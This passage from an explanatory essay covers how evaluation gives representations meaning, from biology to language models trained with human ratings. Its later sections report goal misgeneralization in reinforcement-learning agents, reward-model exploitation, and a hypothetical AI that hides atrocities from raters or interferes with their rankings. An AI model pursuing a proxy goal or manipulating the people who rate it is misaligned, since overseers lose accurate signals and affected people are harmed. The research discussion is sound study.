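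The estimate controls how much the organism changes at random, through mutation or in its behaviour. If $\Delta$ is one such change, then roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(\Delta)\propto\frac{1}{f_{\text{est}}}$$

When the estimate falls from 4 to 1, the variance becomes four times as large and a typical change twice as large. An organism therefore stays much as it is when it is doing well and tries something different when it is in trouble. When it can foresee what a change will do, it uses that knowledge instead of this process.

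Most random changes are harmful, but reproduction can make up for this. Suppose ten organisms each leave half an offspring on average per generation, so their line will soon die out. If random change kills nine of them but lets the tenth and its descendants double each generation, there will be about 1,000 organisms after ten generations. Van Hateren has shown in evolutionary simulations that the mechanism can work.

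An organism whose estimate was unrelated to its real fitness would change at the wrong times, and competitors with better estimates would replace it. Selection therefore keeps the estimate close to real fitness, although the organism produces the estimate internally and could have produced it in many other ways. Van Hateren argues that this makes the estimate *about* fitness, not just causally connected to it. The estimate's components are therefore also about things, so an internal measure of nearby food refers to food because food affects real fitness.

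A component can also be wrong. An animal might leave out a disease that matters, or include the full moon when it makes no difference. Van Hateren uses such irrelevant components to explain how people can think about things that don't exist, such as unicorns. An animal can also combine several components into a symbol for something abstract, such as danger. If animals warn one another, they benefit from making their symbols more alike.

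*Extensive fitness and human cooperation* (2015) points out that a high estimate works as a goal for the organism whatever the estimate represents, but that only fitness would remain a stable goal over evolution. The estimate therefore creates relevance directly, while reference also depends on selection. *Active causation and the origin of meaning* (2013) combines relevance and reference in the term "intrinsic meaning", which covers the drive towards high estimated fitness and the list of things the organism takes into account.

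The simulations support the claim that the mechanism helps organisms adapt, but they don't show that the estimate is about anything, which is a philosophical claim. The theory also faces a difficulty with the frog. If the signal refers to whatever affects real fitness, it refers to food, as on Millikan's account, and infected flies and crows raise the same problem as they do there.

Van Hateren doubts that engineers should copy the mechanism, since robots that reproduced without limit would be a plague. Engineers could instead give robots another goal, such as moving fast, and let success at that goal control the random changes. But moving fast would have little to do with the robots' real fitness, so the goal would influence their behavior without referring to anything in van Hateren's sense. If the robots reproduced and their goals could evolve, the goals would drift back towards reproduction.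 Van Hateren leaves open whether some other design could avoid both problems.

### Relevance from staying alive

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, agree that evaluation comes from the conditions of life but deny that any algorithm can fully capture it. *Relevance realization* is their term for how an organism picks out what matters. They argue that an algorithm works in a "small world", where someone has already defined the problem, while an organism lives in a "large world", where nobody could list in advance everything that might matter. A rule for choosing the relevant features would need another rule to decide which features to consider, and so on without end.

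They think relevance begins with a system that makes itself. A cell's enzymes speed up reactions that make more enzymes and maintain its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. Each part depends on others that the cell also makes, an arrangement called *organizational closure*. If this process stops, the cell dies, so some things are good or bad for it without anyone setting it a goal. For example, a bacterium swims towards sugar because its ancestors survived by doing so, and it doesn't need to intend anything. *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) notes that a thermostat and a house also form a loop, but this isn't organizational closure, because the thermostat doesn't build itself.

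Jaeger and colleagues support their claim with an argument by the biologist Robert Rosen that algorithms can't completely describe a system with this kind of closure. They accept that a computer can simulate parts of such a system. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) restates the argument as the claim that the closure isn't mechanistic, even if each reaction in a cell is.

Someone who thinks cognition is computation can answer that the regress stops at the equipment an agent starts with. Evolution gave the bacterium a way to detect sugar, and an engineer can give a robot a camera and a rule for learning new features. Neither agent needs a complete list. Jaeger and colleagues say that a programmer still supplies the robot's frame and its purpose. But that objection is about where the purpose came from, and a purpose supplied from outside can still be computable. For instance, the simulated animals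 in homeostatic reinforcement learning calculate a reward from their own sodium level.

Rosen's argument is also open to dispute. *Closing the Loop* (2024) uses a set of communicating *X-machines*, which are abstract models of computers, to represent the kind of self-making system that Jaeger and colleagues use. It traces Rosen's difficulty to models that compute one step at a time. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) finds that closure doesn't follow from Rosen's mathematics and treats it as a hypothesis to test on particular organisms. *A Matter of Time* (2026) bases agency on closure and says that people can't yet build machines of this kind, but it doesn't rule them out.

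A simulated cell makes no real enzymes, and nothing dies when someone switches it off, so it has no relevance if relevance requires a life that can end. But an ordinary program can have relevance if the term means how much a representation affects an agent's choices. Even if every algorithm leaves out something about a living cell, we would need a further argument to show that it leaves out relevance.

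### Reference, relevance or both

The accounts disagree about what evaluation can supply:

| Account | Reference | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Yes, through past benefits to the consumer | Assumed, since a consumer already uses the signal |
| Neander | Partly, since selection chooses among things the senses can detect | Not explained |
| Papineau | Yes, through the effects for which selection favoured desires | Yes, through present desires |
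| Demski | Yes, where something optimizes for accuracy | Separate, and depends on the agent's other goals |
| van Hateren | Yes, if selection ties the estimate to real fitness | Yes, through the estimate itself |
| Jaeger and colleagues | Not explained | Yes, through the need to stay alive |

Even where evaluation supplies both reference and relevance, it may do so at different times. Suppose a frog has just eaten and ignores a passing fly. On Millikan's account, the signal from its eyes still means food because of the meals earlier frogs caught, but it has little relevance to what this frog does now. For the rats that suddenly needed salt, relevance rose instead. Their lever became attractive overnight while still predicting the same taste. A change in need can alter relevance at once, but if past success determines reference, reference can change only as new successes build up.

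## A language model trained on text, then on human ratings

A language model learns from text about flies, whereas frogs evolved by catching real ones over millions of years. If past success determines what a representation is about, we need to know what counted as success during the model's training. The standard for success changes partway through, because developers first train the network to predict text, then adjust it with an evaluation signal, which may come from people's ratings or from a program that checks answers.

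### Two stages of training

The network reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In *pre-training*, it starts with random weights and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights to make the real next token more probable. The loss is the surprise of that token, which is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. Suppose the text is "The wheat was too damp to store". If the network gives "store" a probability of 0.2 after the earlier words, the loss is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69.

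The usual loss weights every token equally, like a weather model's loss that gives rain and cloud texture equal weight. So subjects that people write about more take up more of the training, whether or not anyone needs the model to get them right.

*Post-training* usually begins with examples of instructions and good responses, which the network learns to imitate. Developers then use *preference tuning*, in which people compare pairs of answers. In the best-known method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

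$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

The language model then learns to produce answers with higher rewards while staying fairly close to its earlier behaviour. If this worked perfectly, the new probability of each answer would be

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before tuning, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the new model closer to it.

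Suppose a farmer asks whether she can seal damp grain in a silo. Before tuning, the model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no, it will go mouldy" 20% of the time. Raters prefer "no" in 88% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward 2 points higher. Tuning raises the probability of "no" to 65% with $\beta=1$, and to 93% with $\beta=0.5$. If raters preferred "yes" by the same margin, the probability of "no" would fall to 3% with $\beta=1$. The network could hold the same information about damp grain in all these cases, but the ratings change how likely it is to give each answer.

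According to the formula, an answer with zero probability before tuning still has zero probability afterwards, however high its reward. In practice, reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers the model already sometimes produces. But both stages of training adjust the network's weights, so tuning can change the model's internal representations as well as the answers it gives.

Developers can replace the raters with a program when the program can check the result. The program might run the model's code or compare the model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution, then give a reward of 1 or 0.

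### A carousel of numbers

Harnad's problem was about symbols, but a language model turns each token into a *vector*, a long list of numbers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; revised journal version 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how these vectors could refer to anything in the world without people to interpret them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and replies to both of them itself. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt this, because language models often give plausible answers to such questions. But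 even if the castaways never notice the switch, one might still think that the octopus's messages aren't about coconuts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue against this intuition. They begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | Something in the world | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations | "Football" and the feeling of kicking a ball |
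| Relational | Other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | What another speaker means | Two people clearing up an ambiguous remark |
| Epistemic | Stored information | A medical program looking up symptoms |

Coelho Mollo and Millière treat referential grounding as central because the other kinds connect representations only to more representations. Even Harnad's remedy connects the word "horse" to a learner's internal copies of what her eyes received, and we would still have to explain what makes those copies about horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for words such as "and", whose whole meaning may lie in the inferences they permit. Cojocariu (2026, *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*) agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

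On this account, a state inside a system refers to something if it carries information about that thing, as smoke does about fire, and the system uses the state because it carries that information. Carrying the information must also be the state's function, acquired through a history of selection or learning, as teleosemantic theories require. For example, selection favoured some cells in the visual cortex because they detect edges, so these cells misrepresent a drawing when it makes them respond to edges that aren't there.

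Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models easily meet the requirement for information. People write about the world they live in, so their text carries information about it. Even word order can follow the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". The models' connection to the world is indirect, but most people know about enriched uranium only from others and can still refer to it.

Harnad's zebra example suggests an objection. Someone who reads about uranium already knows words such as "metal" and "heavy" from her own experience, just as the learner who had never seen a zebra already knew "horse" and "stripes". A model trained only on text has no such words to start from. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept, in a recent blog post about the paper, that this complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from animals, but they don't think it rules out reference.

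### Selected for telling the truth

The requirement for a history is harder to meet. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and its success depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for further functions that training might give the model's internal states.

Their main argument is about preference tuning. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the one with fewer falsehoods. Tuning will then strengthen the internal states that help the model produce true answers. If the model is asked whether damp grain will go mouldy in a silo, the true answer depends on the grain, not on how often people write that it is safe. The states that help the model answer correctly therefore acquire the function of carrying information about grain. The model can still make things up, because a state can fail to perform its function.

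They also argue, more cautiously, that pre-training may be enough in some areas. If people can describe each of 1,000 situations in 100 ways, a network could memorise all 100,000 descriptions, but it would be more efficient to work out which situation the text is about. This favours networks that represent the situation as a latent variable over those that only store phrases.

Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves from written records of Othello games. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers found patterns in its activity that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The representation was therefore relevant to the network's output, by the same test we applied to the farmer's estimate of rain.

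A board game has fixed pieces and strict rules, unlike most of what people write about. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore expect pre-training to produce reference only in limited areas.

Because their account depends on history, it has an odd consequence, which they illustrate with a version of Swampman. Two networks have identical weights. One got them through pre-training and preference tuning, and the other, by an extraordinary coincidence, through pre-training alone. Any states that got their reference from preference tuning in the first network would refer to nothing in the second. If this is right, a researcher could never tell which network refers to grain by examining the networks alone, and would also have to know how each one was trained.

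Adding a camera or a robot body doesn't guarantee reference either. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and its training rewards nothing else. In the robot system SayCan, a language model divides an instruction into steps, but the model doesn't learn from whether the robot succeeds. More recent systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, train on images, language and movement together. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such training can select internal states because those states help the robot act successfully.

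### Raters don't open the silo

A rater who compares two answers about damp grain relies on what she believes or can look up. Suppose raters are right about 90 questions out of 100. A model that tracks the facts will agree with them 90 times, while a model that tracks their opinions will agree every time. Wherever the model can distinguish the facts from the raters' opinions, the ratings reward it for matching the opinions. Its internal states might then be about what people think happens to damp grain rather than what actually happens.

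The example avoids this difficulty by assuming that the judges always recognise falsehoods. In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that with language models, as with simple industrial controllers, "it is the human being that judges the success". He asks how the two differ, since engineers also tune a controller to behave successfully.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller represents something simple, since they think many simple living things have meaningful internal states. They could also say that raters are often right because the raters, or people they learned from, have dealt with the facts. But then the model's states could be about either grain or opinions about grain, much as the frog's signal could be about either food or dark specks. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries about such indeterminacy misguided, because they see theories of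 content as scientific tools for explaining how a system works. They also suggest that a model's states may represent things that match no human concept.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that tuning is too small a part of training to determine whether a model has meaning, since models are already impressive after pre-training alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive is separate from having meaning. A complicated machine might represent nothing, even though a simple animal can represent its surroundings. They think tuning matters because it introduces a standard of success outside the text, however little it improves the answers.

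*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately make no claim about understanding. They point out that cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them. They think reference may be necessary for understanding but isn't enough.

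*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words get their meaning partly from what a speaker intends, and that language models lack the necessary attitudes. For example, "bank" can mean the side of a river or a place to keep money, and normally the speaker's intention determines which. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that if an internal state about rivers leads a model to write "bank", that state determines the meaning. Someone who thinks meaning requires intention would reject this even if she agreed the state was about rivers.

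### Two tokens for one horse

Researchers have also looked for grounding inside networks that had no preference tuning. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (ICML 2026), Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained small models from random weights on transcripts of conversations with children. The transcripts include notes about the scene, such as a child taking a book from her mother.

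The researchers gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. At the start of training, the two tokens for "horse" were as different to the network as the tokens for "horse" and "table". The only objective was to predict the next token, which did not specify which tokens belonged together.

They then tested 100 common nouns in sentences that the network hadn't seen. In one test, the scene mentioned a child painting a picture of a horse, and the speech began "my favorite animal is the". They compared how strongly the network predicted the spoken word "horse" after this scene and after scenes with a different noun. For a word $v$, the average benefit of the matching scene is

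$$G(v)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(v_{\text{speech}}\mid v_{\text{scene}})}{P(v_{\text{speech}}\mid u_{\text{scene}})}\right]$$

where $u$ is one of the other nouns. If a horse in the scene raised the probability of saying "horse" from 0.005 to 0.02, the benefit would be $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

This benefit grew during training in *transformers*, the kind of network behind most language models, and in Mamba-2, another recent design. The researchers checked whether the networks were only learning which pairs of tokens often appeared near each other. Early in training, the benefit was largest for such pairs. Later this relationship weakened while the benefit kept growing, so co-occurrence couldn't fully explain it. An older kind of network, the LSTM, showed little benefit. It compresses what it has read into a running summary and can't look back at particular words.

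The researchers looked for the connection in *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. Some heads carried information from the scene word to the position from which the network predicted the spoken word. In a 12-layer transformer, these *aggregate heads* were mostly in layers 7 and 8. Other heads, in layers 3 and 4, gathered information into the scene word.

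The researchers then switched heads off and measured the network's surprise at the correct word. After 20,000 training steps, the results were:

| Heads switched off | Surprise | Surprise with random heads off instead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.77 | – |
| Gathering heads | 4.69 | 4.79 |
| Aggregate heads | 5.62 | 4.76 |

Switching off about seven aggregate heads raised the surprise by 0.85, so the network gave the correct word less than half its former probability. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The gathering heads didn't seem to be needed, perhaps because the test sentences were so simple.

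The researchers repeated the experiment with photographs instead of written scenes. A separate network, trained only on images, converted each photograph into vectors. For the mismatched scenes, they used an image generator to replace the object. The effect was slightly weaker but followed the same pattern. Late in training, switching off about 34 aggregate heads raised the surprise from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. Early in training, switching off either group had almost the same effect, so the specialised heads developed as the network learned.

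These results suggest that a network can connect its representations without an evaluation signal. Nobody rated the answers or rewarded the networks for matching scenes to words. The networks learned the connection because it improved their predictions. The prediction loss is also a score, but it would treat equally common words the same whether they named something useful or useless.

However, the scene word "horse" is text that someone wrote in a transcript. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's definitions, the experiment shows relational grounding, and the version with photographs shows something closer to sensorimotor grounding. Wu and colleagues say that the text experiments can be viewed as studies of *symbol binding*, or how symbols become connected to each other. They also present their method as a way to show that a model ties symbols to meaning through its internal mechanism and doesn't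 just correlate them. But switching off a head can show only that the network uses a connection between two representations, not that either of them is about horses.

The experiment therefore leaves open whether prediction alone produces reference. The argument about Othello-GPT would suggest that it sometimes can, if the network came to represent the scene because doing so helped it predict speech. Someone who thinks reference requires success in the world will say the network has only connected two tokens well. In either case, the connection doesn't make horses matter more to the network than tables.

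### Rewards from a text world

A language model can also learn from what happens after it acts. *Grounding LLMs as Autotelic Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Romac, 2026) defines *functional grounding* as aligning an agent's internal representations with its environment so that it can predict events, control them and reach goals. Functional grounding is closer to relevance than Coelho Mollo and Millière's referential grounding, because it includes what the agent can do with its representations.

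In a method called GLAM, a language model receives a goal and a description of its surroundings in a simulated world. It chooses an action, the simulation returns a new description, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model according to its reward. If the goal is to open a red door, the model gets no reward for a plausible sentence about the door unless the door opens. Romac reports that GLAM significantly improved the model's ability to use language to reach goals. But the trained model was sensitive to the format of its instructions. It became more robust when the researchers varied the wording and trained it to represent different wordings of the same situation similarly.

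Task rewards also greatly improved the Qwen2.5 model that practised household tasks in a text simulation. Its training text had included a great deal about knives and countertops, so it had learned many of the right words long before it could reliably finish the tasks.

Later methods deal with rare rewards or too many goals. SAC-GLAM uses *hindsight relabelling*, so an agent that tries to fetch water but picks up a carrot can treat the attempt as a successful example of picking up a carrot. MAGELLAN estimates how much the agent is improving at each goal and favours those where it is improving fastest. It can use similarities between goals to make these estimates. In WorldLLM, a language model improves its predictions by writing theories about its environment in ordinary language and revising them as it explores.

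SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd built in 1968, could also follow instructions to move blocks and cones in a simulated world, but Winograd had written the rules that connected the word "block" to a block. A model trained with GLAM instead learns from success and failure which words go with which objects and actions. The objects are simulated in both cases, so success is weak evidence that a model's word "door" refers to real doors.

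David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton made a more general case for learning from consequences in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to *human prejudgement*, in which people rate an answer or action without seeing its effects. Raters can't reward a strategy they don't recognise as good, so their knowledge limits what the agent can discover. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded rewards*, which come from the environment. For an agent that helps someone get fit, these might include the person's heart rate and sleep quality. People can still provide grounded rewards by reporting consequences, such as how a cake tasted.

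This would also help with the problem of raters' opinions. If the model's reward depended on whether the grain in the silo went mouldy, a mistaken belief that raters shared would no longer be rewarded. But someone has to choose what to measure, and the measure may be imperfect, as heart rate is only a rough guide to fitness. Learning from consequences also means letting some of them happen. A rater who rejects the advice to seal damp grain may save a harvest that would otherwise be lost before the model could learn from the mould. Having raters judge advice before anyone follows it is therefore useful when mistakes do serious harm, even if it teaches the model less about grain.

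### An audit of the red mug

In *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) propose replacing the question of whether a system is grounded with criteria that it can meet to different degrees. An evaluator first specifies the situation, the type of meaning, the disturbances to expect and the range of cases to test. Their example is a robot in a kitchen that hears "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl."

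*Authenticity* requires the robot to connect words to meanings without an outside interpreter. A stronger version requires it to have acquired the connection through learning or evolution. *Preservation* means that single words such as "red" keep their meaning as the robot processes them. *Faithfulness* means that the robot's interpretation should match what the speaker meant, and that training should have selected its internal states because they led to success at this kind of task. *Robustness* means that a typing error or a change in the light shouldn't make the robot pick up something completely different. *Compositionality* means that a robot that understands "left of" and "behind" can also understand "the red mug behind the bowl" in a new kitchen.

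Applied to the evidence on language models, the criteria give a mixed result:

| Criterion | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | Good for connections between tokens, which Wu and colleagues' networks learned from random weights |
| Preservation | Some, since a scene word reliably helped predict its spoken counterpart |
| Faithfulness: matching meaning | Good for many language tasks |
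| Faithfulness: selection for success | Disputed for human ratings, better for goals in a text world |
| Robustness | Mixed, since GLAM's results depended on the format of the instructions until training varied it |
| Compositionality | Little from these experiments, since Wu and colleagues tested single nouns |

Quigley and Maynard reach a similar view of language models. They find that the models' outputs match intended meanings and withstand small disturbances in language tasks, but that training without interaction with the world hasn't selected the models for success at tasks in it. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree on the last point because they think selection for true answers already provides a standard of success outside language. The dispute is over whether a person's judgement that an answer is true can substitute for the success of an action based on it.

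The criteria apply to each kind of task separately, so a model can do well on one and badly on another. If developers tune a model by running the programs it writes, they select it for success at something it does directly. Its representation of a loop in a program might then meet the requirement for selection, while its representation of a red mug still depends on what people have written and how they rated its answers.

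## A coin at the end of the level: when the signal fits more than one concept

Even when an agent is trained on its success at a real task, two goals may lead to the same success throughout training. The reward then fits both, and the agent may learn either one. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past moving and stationary obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward.

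In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in a random place in each level, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had called for the same actions and earned the same reward in every level, so the reward could not favour one over the other. Similarly, if every dark speck in a pond is a fly, the pond can't settle whether a frog's signal means "fly" or "dark speck". Langosco and colleagues call the result *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points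 out that Langosco and colleagues' definition makes "goal-directed" precise but doesn't specify how low the reward has to fall.

An agent running to the end of a level will often hit the coin by accident. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so its successes didn't come from looking for the coin.

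Langosco and colleagues also examined the *critic*, the part of the agent that estimates value. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and adding or removing the coin made no clear difference, so the coin had little relevance to them. The part that chooses actions had learned a different goal from the same reward, and that goal wasn't the coin either. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there.

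In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In training, the reward could have been for the colour or the shape, so whether the agent made a mistake depends on what its designers intended.

### An assistant that books the wrong flight

Shah and colleagues show the same ambiguity with an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a traveller, Alice. It scores each flight by adding up weights for its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant happens to learn weights of 1, −5 and 2, so it scores flights higher for being expensive or flying at night.

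The first three rows below come from one of the two choices in the assistant's training, with prices in, say, hundreds of euros. The last two rows show a new choice.

| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Price 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| *New:* price 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| *New:* price 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

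Both sets of weights pick the first flight in one training choice, and they also agree on the other. On the new choice, the assistant picks the flight Alice likes less. It represents price and time of day correctly and uses both to choose, but the past choices didn't determine whether they should count for or against a flight.

### Collecting keys instead of opening chests

A goal can also fit the reward because reaching it is a step towards earning the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where it needed a key to open each chest and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

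Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Picking up a shield earns no reward. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced times without monsters, and it switched to apples when they were gone.

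Sometimes the mistake is in the reward itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an earlier experiment with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player must climb a ladder to get a key. The agent's reward came from a learned model. This model gave high reward at the top of the ladder because a real reward tended to follow, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

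For example, suppose the agent in the corridor can stand still, and a reward model mistakes the value of $s_4$, which is 1, for its reward. The agent then receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in $s_4$. With a discount of 0.9, standing there forever is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$, while moving on to $s_5$ is worth only 1 because it ends the episode.

### How many unusual levels an agent needs

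The simplest remedy is to vary the training so that achieving one goal no longer always achieves the other. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

Later tests in other games were less encouraging. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. A game with keys and chests needed about the same share of atypical levels. In a third game, where the cheese usually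 lay on a dish, it was enough to separate them in 1% of levels.

A small share of levels with the cheese away from the corner can fail to teach the mouse to seek the cheese, because ordinary training rewards the average score. Suppose one level in a hundred is like this. A mouse that always runs to the corner scores 1 in the other 99 and perhaps 0 in that one, for an average of 0.99. If training stops once the score is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may end with a mouse that still always runs to the corner.

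Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried training on *regret*, the gap between the agent's score in a level and the best score anyone could get there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a level and $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$ in that level. The mouse's regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it isn't. A second program searches for levels with high regret, which are otherwise rare, and gives the agent more of them. The researchers prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the lowest possible would also score within 0.01 of the best in any mix of these levels.

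In practice, the program has to find the right levels and work out the best possible score in each. The most advanced version, which could also edit levels and calculated the best score exactly, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished between the goals. When it had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The agent rarely did well in the unusual levels, so the program underestimated the best possible score there.

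All of this assumes that the reward is right in the unusual levels. The designers of the maze could guarantee that because they wrote the rule that rewards finding cheese, but a person rating outcomes may not notice that anything unusual has happened.

### A genocide outside the picture

John Wentworth, who studies how to make AI systems pursue what people value, gives an example in *The Pointers Problem*. An AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, there is a genocide in a country that the pictures don't show. She would much prefer the world without it, but she ranks the two equally.

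Suppose a genocide lowers a world's worth by 100 points, and she thinks each world has a 1% chance of one outside the frame. She scores both worlds at −1, when the correct scores are −100 for the world with the genocide and 0 for the other. If a picture shows mass graves, she gives that world −100. An AI that learns from her rankings may infer that she dislikes seeing mass graves in the news, and favour worlds where nobody reports them.

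Wentworth describes the difficulty using an ideal decision-maker. The agent has a causal model of the world with variables $X$. It chooses the action $a$ that gives the highest expected utility, where utility $u$ measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,u(X)\mid do(a)\,\big]$$

The notation $do(a)$ means that the agent brings $a$ about and doesn't merely observe it. Most variables in $X$ are latent. For example, people's eyes receive light, but people care about the trees, cars and other people they infer from it.

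The agent needs to calculate only how its options differ in $X$, so it can ignore any part of $X$ that its action won't change. Someone can therefore value the happiness of a stranger she will never meet or think about. But we can't tell how much she values it by watching her choices, because none of them affect the stranger.

To help her, an AI has to find what each of her latent variables corresponds to in the world or in its own model. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*. A variable may have no counterpart in either. She may never have estimated its value, or it may be something no amount of sensory data would settle, such as whether a stranger's smile is sincere. Her whole model may also predict badly, which makes it unclear what its variables stand for.

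Asking her to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this. She can't work out all of an action's effects, and the action may not fit her model at all. Wentworth's example is someone from before modern science who has to judge genetic engineering. The AI can use her model, which makes bad predictions, or its own, which may contain nothing that matches what she cares about.

### Happiness, depression and ghosts

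The genocide example is mainly about the difference between a thing and someone's estimate of it. The person ranking the worlds wants people to be alive and well, not just to believe that they are. Her model already contains the right variable, and she would change her ranking if she knew the facts. But an AI that aimed only for high rankings would have no reason to tell her, and might interfere with the ranking itself.

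Some psychologists think that the symptoms of depression, such as poor sleep, low mood and tiredness, keep one another going and have no single hidden cause. An AI's model might likewise contain only the symptoms and the links between them. Many people, though, think of depression as the hidden cause. If one of them asks the AI to cure her depression, no single variable in its model corresponds to her request, even if the AI predicts her symptoms better than she does.

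The AI could adopt her model, but then it would lose what it knows about the links. Aiming to make her believe she is cured would be worse. A more promising standard is to ask which models she would trust to track what she cares about. A patient may trust a psychiatrist's judgement of her depression over her own, even if the psychiatrist doesn't think it has a single cause. This standard doesn't require the AI to have her concept, but it depends on her being able to recognise a better model.

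Wentworth uses ghosts as an example of a concept that matches nothing. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are none, neither improving her estimate nor translation will help. The loss may be small if all she did was light incense. But if she is honest and hard-working because she thinks it pleases her ancestors' ghosts, she has to decide what she now has reason to do when she learns that they don't exist, and she may not trust her first reaction.

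One reply is that few people's values depend so heavily on one belief. Someone who stops believing in ghosts still wants to protect her family, because that concern never depended on ghosts. This limits the damage, but leaves open what an AI should do about the values that did.

### When four cells become five

The same problem can arise inside a single agent when it improves its model. Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*, where an agent's *ontology* is the set of states and things in its model. In his example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, the goal no longer has a definite meaning.

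The agent could avoid this if its goal were about its sensory inputs, because those stay the same. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, rejects that solution because designers care about changes in the world, and inputs are only a proxy for those changes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes writing specifications that pick out the right objects in whatever model the agent learns. This works only if something in the new model fits the specification.

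De Blanc's method translates the new model's states into old ones. The translation, $\phi$, gives each new state a probability of matching each old state, and the worth of a new state is the average worth of the old states it might match. A second translation, $\phi^{-1}$, maps old states to new ones and needn't be an exact inverse of $\phi$.

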